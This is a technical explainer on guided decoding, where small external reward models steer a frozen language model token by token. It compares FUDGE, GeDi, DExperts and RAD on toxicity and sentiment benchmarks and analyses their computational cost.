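# Speed and accuracy when external reward models guide text generation

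## How an external model steers a frozen language model

Guided decoding controls what a language model writes without changing the model. As the model generates text, a second, usually much smaller model scores the possible next words, and a simple rule uses those scores to make some words more likely and others less likely. Researchers have used the technique mostly to prevent toxic text and control sentiment, and more recently to make answers more helpful or less harmful. It is also called weighted decoding, reward-guided decoding and inference-time alignment, though the last term also covers some other methods.

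The base model is the language model being steered, and its parameters stay frozen. The scorer is the second model, also called an expert, a discriminator, a reward model or a value function. The main engineering difficulty is speed, because every step offers many possible next words. The fast way of scoring them all limits which scores the scorer can produce.

### One step of generation

Language models work with tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The prompt and the text generated so far together make up the prefix. In one forward pass, meaning one run of the model over new input, the base model turns the prefix into a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research ran, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The raw scores are logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities by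 raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z(v \mid x)}}{\sum_u e^{z(u \mid x)}}$$

Here x is the prefix, v is a token, z is its logit, and u runs over the vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process.

Sampling from the whole vocabulary fairly often produces an unsuitable token, because thousands of such tokens each have a tiny probability and these add up. Top-k sampling, a common remedy, keeps only the k tokens with the highest logits (k might be 20 or 50), gives all the others probability zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. It also reduces the work of steering, because the scorer has to evaluate only k candidates instead of 50,000.

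### The steering rule

The rule itself is short: the new logit is the base logit plus β times the score. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, write it with the top-k cutoff built in:

$$z(v \mid x) = \begin{cases} z_{\text{base}}(v \mid x) + \beta\, r(v \mid x) & \text{if } v \text{ is among the top } k \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

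The term r is the scorer's rating of token v after prefix x, and β is the steering strength. Softmax turns a logit of minus infinity into a probability of exactly zero. (Papers also write the strength as λ, w or 1/β. Here β always multiplies the score, so a larger β means stronger steering.)

Suppose the prefix is "The food at the new café was", k is 3, and the scorer rates from 0 to 1 how positive the text is likely to be.

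| Candidate | Base logit | Reward | Probability at β = 0 | New logit at β = 2 | Probability at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| great | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 0.67 |
| okay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 0.11 |

At β = 0 the external model has no effect, and "awful" is the most likely continuation. At β = 2 the probability of "great" is twice what it was at β = 0, and that of "awful" has fallen by more than half. At β = 10 "great" would have a probability of about 0.99, so sampling would be almost deterministic.

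The probability of "okay" falls even though its reward is five times that of "awful". As Deng and Raffel (2023) point out in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, adding β times the reward to a logit is the same as multiplying the token's probability by e to the power of β times the reward and then rescaling. The multipliers in the example are 1.22 for "awful", 2.72 for "okay" and 6.05 for "great". Their average, weighted by the original probabilities, is 3.00, and a token's probability rises only if its multiplier exceeds that average. Only differences in reward therefore matter, so adding 5 to every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged.

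The cutoff also restricts steering to continuations to which the base model already assigns fairly high probability. If the base model ranks "superb" fourth and the cutoff excludes it, the scorer cannot bring it back, however high its reward. This restriction protects fluency, but it also makes it impossible to get text that the base model would almost never write.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) still applies this rule, but with log-probabilities in place of logits. The result is the same because the two differ by a constant that softmax cancels. The rule is appealing partly because, for complete answers, a tilt of this form gives the highest expected reward for a given KL divergence, a measure of how far the steered distribution has moved from the base model's. This guarantee generally fails for single tokens, because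 scoring a token exactly would require averaging over everything that might follow it. Scorers approximate that average, and Chittepu and colleagues note that methods differ mainly in how they define or approximate the score.

### Why steer, and what access it takes

A developer could instead train the base model further until it writes the desired kind of text, but Deng and Raffel list several drawbacks. Further training can be prohibitively expensive for very large models, it can make the model worse at text unlike the new training data, and the work done on one model does not carry over to the next. A scorer, by contrast, can serve many base models. Chittepu and colleagues add that requirements change, so a developer may have to repeat the training for each application, group of users or safety policy. With steering, an operator can also run the same two models at β = 2 for one user and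 β = 10 for another, or switch the scorer off.

However, a developer retrains a model once, while a scorer adds computation to every token the system generates. Deng and Raffel also concede that, before their own work, weighted decoding often did worse than retraining. Best-of-N sampling, a cruder method that also leaves the base model frozen, generates several complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the experiments of Chittepu and colleagues, it did better than the token-by-token methods and came close to fine-tuned models. Avoiding retraining is therefore not enough reason to choose token-level steering, since Best-of-N avoids it too.

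It also needs more access to the base model than Best-of-N, which needs only finished text. The steering rule requires the logits (or log-probabilities) of the top k tokens at every step. Usually the two models must also share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. According to OpenAI's help pages, token IDs depend on the model, and a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits. If token 1,000 is "great" for the scorer and a comma for the base model, adding the two models' values for that token is meaningless. A scorer that takes each candidate as input can avoid this problem by converting the candidate back to text first, though this is somewhat slower and less convenient.

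In 2024, Troshin and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume access to the top-k logits, either directly or through a commercial API (the interface that lets outside programs use a company's model). That assumption mostly no longer holds for the leading commercial models.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the developer reference as of late November 2026, still lists a parameter for requesting the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though a request may return fewer. A second parameter adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. This is the same addition as in the steering rule, but the numbers are fixed for the whole request, while a scorer produces new ones after every token. Support for the log-probability settings differs by model. In *Using GPT-6*, a guide from October 2026, OpenAI tells developers to remove them unless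 the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Sol and the small GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

Programs written for OpenAI's library can call Claude models through a compatibility layer. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and logit adjustments, and the log-probability field in its responses is always empty.

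Google introduced log-probabilities on its Vertex AI platform in a 2025 developer post, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, but later withdrew them. When a developer posting as J_Kvt asked about their absence on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that leaving them out of all 3.X models is intentional. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but Google Cloud's official release notes are consistent with it, because Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also ignore custom values for the standard sampling controls (temperature, top-k and top-p).

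In practice, then, guided decoding is a technique for people who run open-weight models on their own hardware, and for the companies themselves.

### Two kinds of scorer

A scorer can produce the k ratings in two ways. A per-candidate scorer takes the prefix plus one candidate and returns one number, so it processes k inputs per step. A one-pass scorer takes only the prefix and returns a number for every token in the vocabulary at once.

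```
PER-CANDIDATE SCORER: k inputs per step

  "...café was" + "awful"  ->  scorer  ->  0.1
  "...café was" + "great"  ->  scorer  ->  0.9
  "...café was" + "okay"   ->  scorer  ->  0.5

ONE-PASS SCORER: 1 input per step

  "...café was"  ->  scorer  ->  awful 0.1, great 0.9, okay 0.5,
                                 and a score for every other token
```

Troshin and colleagues call per-candidate scorers V-style and one-pass scorers Q-style, after the reinforcement learning functions V, which gives the value of a state, and Q, which gives the value of each action available in a state. Among the early systems, FUDGE (2021) and Deng and Raffel's RAD (2023) are V-style, while GeDi and DExperts (both 2021) are Q-style.

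The trade-off comes from where the candidate enters the computation. In a per-candidate scorer, the candidate passes through every layer together with the prefix, so the network can in principle detect any interaction between the two, such as a surname that is harmless after one first name and defamatory after another. This requires k evaluations per token, so a 500-token answer with k = 20 takes 10,000 evaluations, while a one-pass scorer needs 500. The one-pass scorer compresses the prefix into a single vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and compares it with one stored vector per token. Each score therefore depends on the prefix only through this summary, and the length of the summary vector caps the rank of the table of scores that the model can represent. Whether the cap does any harm depends on how complicated the right scores are, which varies with the task and has to be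 determined empirically.

### How researchers test steering

Researchers evaluated most of the systems from 2021 to 2024 on the same two tests, usually with GPT-2 Large as the base model. The GPT-2 Large results are now dated, but they include the most careful comparisons of the two kinds of scorer.

The toxicity test uses RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Samuel Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. According to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023), Gehman's team took about 100,000 sentences from a corpus of web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and split each into a prompt and a continuation. The toxicity scores came from the Perspective API, a free classifier run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores short texts from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful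 or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

To test a steering method, researchers sample 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and score them all with Perspective. They report the average maximum toxicity, which is each prompt's highest score averaged over all prompts, and the toxic rate, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. For two prompts with highest scores of 0.62 and 0.18, the average maximum toxicity is 0.40 and the toxic rate is 50%.

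Both numbers describe the worst case, which makes them look alarming. If each continuation independently had a 1% chance of being toxic, about 22% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25. The numbers also can't be compared with those from setups that draw fewer continuations, such as HELM, a large Stanford benchmark of language models that draws only five per prompt.

The sentiment test is similar. Deng and Raffel used 2,500 negative, 5,000 neutral and 2,500 positive prompts, again with 25 continuations each, and tried to steer the text towards the opposite sentiment, or away from neutral. The positive rate is the share of continuations labelled positive by a small public classifier, a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on the SST-2 set of film-review sentences. Deng and Raffel note that two of the retraining methods they compared, Quark and PPO, used this same classifier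 during training, which gave those methods an advantage. Their own scorer had a smaller advantage of the same kind, since its training data included SST-2.

A method could pass both tests by writing the same pleasant sentence every time, or by writing nonsense, so researchers also measure text quality. The most common measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token that a larger model, typically GPT-2 XL, assigns to the continuation given its prompt. A perplexity of 20 means that the larger model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but dull and repetitive text also scores low. Researchers therefore also measure diversity, the number of distinct two-token and three-token sequences relative to the length of the text. Some papers also report MAUVE, a measure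 from 2021 that compares two collections of text, normally one machine-written and one human-written. It converts each text to a vector, groups the vectors into clusters and measures how similarly the two collections are distributed across the clusters, with 1 as the best score.

These numbers mean little alone because they all depend on β. Raising β lowers toxicity but eventually raises perplexity. Suppose method A reaches an average maximum toxicity of 0.20 at a perplexity of 40, and method B reaches 0.25 at a perplexity of 20. These results don't show which scorer is better, since A may just be steering more strongly. Using the same β for both would not help, because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 and dividing β by 10 leaves the system's behavior unchanged. Researchers can instead run each method at a range of strengths, plot toxicity against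 perplexity, and see which curve is lower at the same perplexity. Deng and Raffel plot RAD this way, varying k as well as β. If two curves cross, the better method depends on how much fluency the user will give up.

### The toxicity judge and its closure

The weak point of the toxicity test is the Perspective classifier, which Jigsaw has kept retraining, often without announcing it. The same text can therefore get a different score a few months later. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 by sending old text back through the API. In RealToxicityPrompts, 21,744 prompts had counted as toxic in 2020, but only 11,676 did in February 2023. The dataset was designed to have 25,000 full sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale, and only about 5,200 were in that range after rescoring.

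The drop was uneven, so it changed rankings as well as scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text of the 37 models in HELM, 13 models got a new value on its main toxicity measure, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although the benchmark was only about six months old. Results for steering and retraining methods shifted as well. The average maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on identical text, but it compared less well with older methods than it had before. A new paper that copies its competitors' scores from old papers but gets fresh scores for its own output will therefore tend to make its own method look better by comparison than it is.

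Comparing toxicity scores fairly requires rescoring all the text at the same time. Deng and Raffel did this for all their baselines, so the comparisons within their paper are sound. Scores from different papers are not comparable unless the later researchers rescored the earlier text, and a gap of a few points between papers from different years is almost uninformative.

Researchers will soon be unable to rescore text with Perspective API. Jigsaw states in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the API will stay active until 31 December 2026 and that users will get no help moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests after February, so as of early December 2026 only those who already had access can use the API, for a few more weeks. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) archived its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from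 77 datasets. The archive provides a reference point for existing text, but it has no scores for continuations that a new system writes in 2027. Anyone who wants to compare that system with RAD will have to run both again and score the outputs with another judge.

The candidates for that job also have problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name, which is how the trouble with Perspective started. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers alongside them.

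Perspective also supplied training labels for some of the systems it later graded, including DExperts, a problem that rescoring would not have fixed. RAD's scorer learned from comments labelled by human annotators, but Jigsaw published that dataset too. A low toxicity score therefore partly measures how well the scorer agrees with Perspective, including its errors. Perspective is known to flag African-American English and text about gay people too often, and a scorer trained on similar labels could get a better result by steering the base model away from such text altogether. The problem matters less when comparing a per-candidate scorer with a one-pass scorer trained on the same labels, since both have the same unfair advantage. Perplexity and diversity do not depend on Jigsaw, and anyone with the generated text can still check them because the weights of GPT-2 XL are public.

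## FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts: the first two ways of scoring tokens

FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts were all public by May 2021. FUDGE scores each candidate token separately with a classifier, while GeDi and DExperts score all the candidates in one pass, using language models trained on labelled text.

### FUDGE: predicting how the text will turn out

A classifier trained on finished texts is of limited use halfway through a sentence, when the text is not yet formal, rude or on topic. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) therefore trained classifiers on unfinished text. They cut each labelled text off after every token and gave each piece the label of the complete text. A 30-token formal email yields 30 training examples, all labelled formal, and the shortest is the email's first token. The classifier learns to estimate how likely a text with a given beginning is to have the attribute once it is complete.

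Bayes' rule shows how to combine that estimate with the base model:

$$P(v \mid x, a) \propto P(v \mid x)\; P(a \mid x, v)$$

Here a is the attribute. The first factor on the right comes from the base model, and the second comes from the classifier, which reads the prefix with candidate v attached. In the steering rule, this makes the score the logarithm of the classifier's probability and sets β to 1. If the three rewards in the café example were classifier probabilities, "great" would rise from 0.33 to 0.72, "awful" would fall from 0.55 to 0.13, and "okay" would rise from 0.12 to 0.15. Yang and Klein note that β would be easy to change, but they keep it at 1 because any other value departs from Bayes' rule.

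FUDGE's most demanding test was poetry. GPT-2 Medium received the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to add a line that was in iambic pentameter, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. Three small classifiers, one per requirement, each added a log-probability to the logits. A rule-based checker accepted 44% of the resulting lines, compared with 21% from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the task and none from unsteered GPT-2 or PPLM, an earlier method that uses a classifier's gradients to alter the base model's internal activations. The checker accepted 45% of Shakespeare's own lines, largely because it rejects loose rhymes and dropped syllables. FUDGE's lines were less fluent than those of unsteered GPT-2, with a perplexity of 71 against 44.

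One of the successes shows why predicting the future helps. The first line ended in "fear", and FUDGE produced "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." The line had seven syllables through "That's", so adding "clear" next would have rhymed but left it two syllables short. "Pretty" filled the gap. A scorer that checked only whether the next word rhymed would not have favored "pretty".

Yang and Klein also tested topic control, with 420 texts of 80 tokens on seven topics. They gave each method a list of topic words and counted how many different words from a hidden list of related words appeared in each text. FUDGE averaged 0.59, PPLM 0.48 and unsteered GPT-2 0.22. A baseline that simply raised the logits of the listed words averaged 0.14, because it kept repeating them. FUDGE's lead over PPLM was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), but human raters saw a bigger difference,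 judging 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, against 45% of PPLM's. In a third test, on translation from Spanish, FUDGE raised the average formality score only from 0.45 to 0.51, without losing accuracy.

FUDGE runs its classifier on k candidates for every token it generates, and Yang and Klein set k to 200. In the topic test, 100 candidates gave a score of 0.54 and 400 gave 0.61, so going beyond 200 gained little. The test required at least 6.7 million candidate evaluations but took only 15 minutes on one GPU, because the classifiers were small LSTMs, an older type of network that requires much less computation than GPT-2. With a large transformer as the classifier, 200 runs per token would require a lot of computation.

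### GeDi: one model with two labels

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare et al., 2021) classifies every possible next token without feeding any of them to the scorer. The scorer is a class-conditional language model, trained on texts with their labels placed in front. Given the label "positive", it predicts the words that tend to come next in positive text, and likewise for "negative".

At each step, GeDi runs this model on the prefix under both labels, the wanted one (+) and the unwanted one (−). If both classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns the two sets of predictions into a classification:

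$$P(+ \mid x, v) = \frac{P_+(x, v)}{P_+(x, v) + P_-(x, v)}$$

P₊(x, v) is the probability of the whole text so far, including v, under the wanted label. It equals P₊(x) times P₊(v | x). The system already has the first factor from earlier steps, and a single run of a language model gives the second for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the prefix is neutral, and "great" has a probability of 0.06 under the positive label and 0.02 under the negative one. Its classification probability is then 0.06 / 0.08, or 0.75. For "awful", with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.09, it is 0.10.

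GeDi multiplies the base model's probability for each token by this classification probability raised to a power, which plays the role of β. The recommended power for detoxification was 30, so a token with a classification probability of 0.55 gets about 17 times the weight of one with 0.50. The power has to be high partly because Krause and colleagues scale the log-probabilities down as the text gets longer, which stops the classifier from becoming overconfident but also shrinks the differences between tokens. They reported that GeDi gave stronger control than PPLM at more than 30 times the speed.

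### DExperts: an expert minus an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the classification step. They fine-tuned two language models, an expert on wanted text and an anti-expert on unwanted text, and added the difference between their logits to the base model's:

$$z(v \mid x) = z_{\text{base}}(v \mid x) + \beta\,\bigl(z_+(v \mid x) - z_-(v \mid x)\bigr)$$

This is the same as multiplying each token's base probability by (P₊ / P₋)^β and rescaling. Before rescaling, a token's probability rises if the expert assigns it a higher probability than the anti-expert does.

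GeDi and DExperts use the same kind of evidence differently. Let δ be the logarithm of P₊(v | x) / P₋(v | x) for a token, and let s be the corresponding log-ratio for the prefix. DExperts' score is δ. GeDi's, ignoring the length scaling, is

$$\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s + \delta)}}$$

When the prefix clearly resembles unwanted text, s is very negative and GeDi's score is almost exactly s + δ. Since s is the same for every token, it cancels, and GeDi steers in nearly the same way as DExperts. When the prefix clearly resembles wanted text, GeDi's score is close to zero for nearly every token, so it has little effect on which token is chosen. DExperts steers equally strongly in both cases.

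For detoxification, Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had marked. They then steered GPT-2 Large at β = 2 on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating the usual 25 continuations for each.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
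|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 Large, further trained on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, GPT-2 Small experts | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, GPT-2 Large experts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.33 |

DExperts beat GeDi on both toxicity and fluency. The toxicity scores are from the 2021 version of Perspective, but DExperts still scored better when Deng and Raffel rescored the texts in 2023. GeDi's average maximum toxicity fell to 0.242 and DExperts' to 0.201. Small experts reduced toxicity about as well as large ones, but the text was somewhat less fluent. Liu and colleagues needed only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning to get toxicity down to roughly GeDi's level.

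However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the two formulas. Liu and colleagues used the published GeDi model, which had different training data and came with its own recommended settings, including a penalty on repeated words. The table also shows GeDi at only one strength. Some of the gap in perplexity could come from these settings.

In the sentiment test, 36% of DExperts' continuations of negative prompts were positive, compared with 27% of GeDi's. The training data probably don't explain this gap, since GeDi did slightly worse when Liu and colleagues retrained it on the film reviews they had used for DExperts.

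### What a step costs

Troshin and colleagues count one scorer call per step for GeDi and two for DExperts. The count of one understates GeDi's computation, because its single scorer model has to process two labelled copies of the prefix, even if a GPU does so in parallel. Deng and Raffel count two passes for each system, and the measured times support them. With scorers of the same size (GPT-2 Medium), DExperts took 0.24 seconds per continuation and GeDi took 0.28.

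The scorer's size relative to the base model affects the added computation more than whether it makes one pass or two. Deng and Raffel estimate that GeDi multiplies the computation for GPT-2 Large by 1.9 and DExperts by 3.0. The figures differ only because they assume medium-sized scorers for GeDi and large ones for DExperts. With LLaMA 65B, a 2023 model with 65 billion parameters, as the base model, the same scorers add only 1% and 2%.

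### Modelling a class of text or predicting a reward

FUDGE trains its classifier to predict how likely the finished text is to have the desired attribute, which is what matters for steering. DExperts trains one model to predict the next word in toxic comments and another in non-toxic comments, and the steering signal is a by-product.

In theory this should not matter. By Bayes' rule, the ratio P₊(v | x) / P₋(v | x) is the factor by which token v changes the odds that the text belongs to the wanted class. Two perfect language models would therefore provide all the information a perfect classifier would, including information about how the text is likely to continue.

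Real models make errors, and next-word training does little to correct the ones that matter here. Suppose a rare insult has a probability of 0.0002 in toxic comments and 0.00001 in others. The ratio of 20 is a strong sign of toxicity. If the anti-expert wrongly estimates the probability in toxic comments as 0.00002, the ratio falls to 2, but the average training loss hardly changes because the word is so rare. Most of the training goes into grammar, subject matter and common words, which have little to do with toxicity.

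The sentiment experts learn the topic of their training texts as well as the sentiment. When Liu and colleagues generated text directly from the positive expert, 44% of continuations after negative prompts were positive, more than with DExperts, but perplexity rose to 64. The text also tended to drift towards films, because the expert had been trained on film reviews. Subtracting the anti-expert removes much of this drift, since it was trained on film reviews too. When DExperts used the base model in place of the expert, only 4% of continuations after negative prompts were positive. The subtraction can cancel only what the two sets of training texts have in common. If toxic comments are more often about politics than non-toxic ones, for example, the difference will also steer away from politics.

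Splitting the data into two classes also loses information. A comment that half the annotators found toxic counts the same as one that all of them found toxic, and comments that only a few found toxic are left out. A scorer trained to predict a reward between 0 and 1 can use all of this information.

GeDi is a partial exception. Classifiers built from language models tend to be weaker than those trained directly to classify, so Krause and colleagues added a classification loss to GeDi's training. This makes it harder to blame GeDi's results on the training objective alone.

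Troshin and colleagues later compared DExperts with RAD-Q, a scorer trained to reproduce a reward model's predictions. They ran both on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts with k = 20, varying the steering strength of each. RAD-Q had the better trade-off between toxicity and fluency and needed one pass per step, while DExperts needed two. A new run was necessary because the older perplexity figures are not comparable. Unsteered GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 25.5 in the DExperts paper and 11.3 in Deng and Raffel's, but DExperts has 32.4 in both. Deng and Raffel took most of their baseline figures from earlier papers.

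Neither scorer in the rerun processes candidates one at a time, so that cannot explain RAD-Q's advantage. Troshin and colleagues plausibly attribute the advantage to the training objective, but the training data also differed. RAD-Q learned indirectly from graded toxicity labels, through the reward model it imitated, while DExperts was trained on two separate sets of comments. Separating the two explanations would require training both kinds of scorer on identical data.

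## RAD: a separate reward calculation for every candidate token

Deng and Raffel presented reward-augmented decoding (RAD) in December 2023. Like FUDGE, it scores each candidate separately, but its scorer is a transformer and learns from graded labels instead of yes-or-no ones. Running a transformer k times for every generated token would be very slow if each run started from the beginning of the text, and much of the design is meant to avoid that.

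### Training on unfinished text

Deng and Raffel started from GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and replaced its output layer with one that produces a single number. For detoxification, they fine-tuned this model on two million online comments with toxicity labels between 0 and 1. As in FUDGE, every prefix of a comment carries the label of the whole comment, and the training loss compares the model's prediction after each token with that label:

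$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - y)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

Here l is the number of tokens in the comment, r_t is the prediction after token t, and y is the label. The divisor is the sum of the weights 1, 2, ..., l. In a comment of four tokens, the four predictions count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the loss. In a comment of 30 tokens, the second half counts for 74% and the first token for only 0.2%. This makes sense because a comment that begins with "You" could turn out to be praise or abuse.

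Several comments with different labels may begin with the same prefix. Troshin and colleagues show that the prediction that minimizes the loss is then a weighted average of the comments' labels. Shorter comments get larger weights. Suppose "You are" (two tokens) begins a 5-token comment labelled 0.9 and a 20-token comment labelled 0.1. The second token has a weight of 2/15 in the first comment and 2/210 in the second, so the best prediction is 0.85 rather than the unweighted average of 0.5. It is unclear how much this matters in practice.

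The average also reflects how online commenters continued a prefix, which may differ from how the base model would continue it. If the resulting error is the same for all candidates, it has no effect on the probabilities, which depend only on differences in reward. The scorer's mean squared error on held-out comments was 0.0147, or a typical error of about 0.12.

### The decoding loop

Each step of generation then works as follows:

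1. The base model processes the newest token, and the program keeps the k tokens with the highest logits.
2. The program attaches each candidate to the prefix, which gives k texts that differ only in their last token.
3. The scorer predicts a reward for each of these texts.
4. The program multiplies the rewards by β, adds them to the logits and applies softmax.
5. The program draws one token, appends it to the prefix and returns to step 1, until it draws the end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

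For detoxification the program reverses the direction of the score, so that less toxic text gets a higher reward.

Deng and Raffel used values of β from 10 to 500, far above the 2 that Liu and colleagues used for DExperts. The scales differ because RAD's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one more token usually changes the predicted toxicity of a comment only slightly. At β = 100, a reward difference of 0.01 between two candidates multiplies the relative probability of the higher-reward one by about 2.7, and a difference of 0.05 multiplies it by about 150.

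### Why reading left to right saves work

In a transformer, each token's internal representation depends on other tokens through a mechanism called attention. RAD's scorer is unidirectional, so each token's representation depends only on that token and earlier ones. Adding a token at the end therefore changes nothing that the model has already computed. The program can store the intermediate results, two vectors per token in each layer, in a key-value cache and run only the new token through the network. A bidirectional classifier such as BERT can't use a cache this way, because adding a token changes the representations of the earlier ones.

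Without a cache, the scorer processes k texts of t tokens each at step t. Over a text of T tokens, this adds up to k·T(T+1)/2 tokens, which is of order k·T². With a cache, it processes k tokens per step, or k·T in total. For k = 20, excluding the prompt, the cache reduces the count from 4,200 tokens to 400 when T = 20, and from about 2.5 million to 10,000 when T = 500.

These are counts of tokens, and the computation per token still grows with the length of the text because each new token attends to everything before it. In Deng and Raffel's approximation, attention adds a fraction c/(12d) to the rest of the computation, where c is the number of tokens in the text and d is the hidden size, the length of the vector that represents each token. Their texts had fewer than 50 tokens and GPT-2 Small has d = 768, so attention added about half a percent. For a scorer with d = 2,048 and a text of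 100,000 tokens, attention would take about four times as much computation as everything else.

### What k candidates cost

Let n be the number of parameters in the scorer and m the number in the base model, leaving out the embedding tables that convert tokens to vectors. A forward pass uses each parameter for roughly one multiplication and one addition, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. An unsteered step costs 2m operations, and scoring k candidates adds 2kn. Steering therefore multiplies the computation by

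$$\frac{2m + 2kn}{2m} = 1 + \frac{k\,n}{m}$$

GPT-2 Small has about 85 million parameters by this count and GPT-2 Large about 708 million. With k = 20, the factor is 1 + 20 × 85/708, or 3.4. Deng and Raffel get the same factor in their appendix by counting operations per token, with 1.42 billion for the base model and 3.40 billion for the 20 scorer evaluations. With LLaMA 65B as the base model, which needs 128.85 billion operations per token, the same 3.40 billion for scoring gives a factor of 1.03. The other factors below use the same formula.

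| Base model | Operations per token, unsteered (billions) | Cost factor, k = 20 | Cost factor, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1.42 | 3.40 | 7.00 |
| LLaMA 7B | 12.89 | 1.26 | 1.66 |
| LLaMA 13B | 25.17 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| LLaMA 33B | 63.80 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| LLaMA 65B | 128.85 | 1.03 | 1.07 |

The estimate omits the base model's output layer, which produces about 50,000 logits. Including it would lower the factor for GPT-2 Large from 3.4 to about 3.2. A one-pass scorer the size of GPT-2 Small would have a factor of about 1.1, so nearly all of RAD's extra computation comes from evaluating the candidates separately. *Sailing by the Stars (2025)*, a survey of learning from rewards, also identifies querying the reward model for each candidate as the main obstacle to efficient decoding with RAD and similar methods.

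### Computation, waiting time and memory

Doing 3.4 times as much computation need not make a user wait 3.4 times as long, because the candidates don't depend on one another and a GPU can process all k as a batch. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that memory usually limits the speed of token-by-token generation more than arithmetic does. The processor is idle much of the time while the model's weights arrive from memory, and the GPU has to load the scorer's weights only once for a batch of 20 candidates. On a lightly used GPU, scoring 20 candidates may therefore take little longer than scoring one.

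However, the scorer can't start until the base model has produced its candidates, and the base model can't continue until the program has drawn a token, so the two delays add up at every step. A one-pass scorer needs only the prefix, so it can run at the same time as the base model. RAD's batching advantage also shrinks on a busy server. A GPU that is already processing many users' texts together has less idle arithmetic capacity, so the extra computation adds time.

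A simple implementation of RAD also needs extra memory because it keeps a separate copy of the scorer's cache for each candidate. The scorer, GPT-2 Small, stores 18,432 numbers per token in this cache, or about 37 kilobytes at 16-bit precision. For a 50-token text, 20 copies take up 37 megabytes, much less than the 250 megabytes of the scorer's weights. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-2's maximum, they take up about 755 megabytes, three times as much as the weights. The tests of RAD used continuations of at most 20 tokens, so they provide little evidence about memory use with long texts.

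Simply copying the cache becomes impossible with larger scorers and longer texts. According to *PackKV (2025)*, a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model needs 50 gigabytes of cache for a 100,000-token text, compared with 14 gigabytes for its weights. Twenty copies would need 1,000 gigabytes. Batching doesn't help with caches as it does with weights, because the processor has to read every copy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models (2026)* notes that, in general, memory bandwidth limits attention however large the batch is, because each sequence has its own cache. Deng and Raffel acknowledge that copying caches uses GPU memory and reduces throughput, the total number of tokens the system can generate per second.

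Most of this copying is avoidable because the candidates share the whole prefix. *Bifurcated Attention (2024)* describes how parallel continuations can read a single shared cache, with exactly the same results and much less memory traffic. *Hydragen (2024)* extends sharing to trees of texts. That would suit RAD well, since 25 continuations can share a prompt and the 20 candidates at each step share a continuation.

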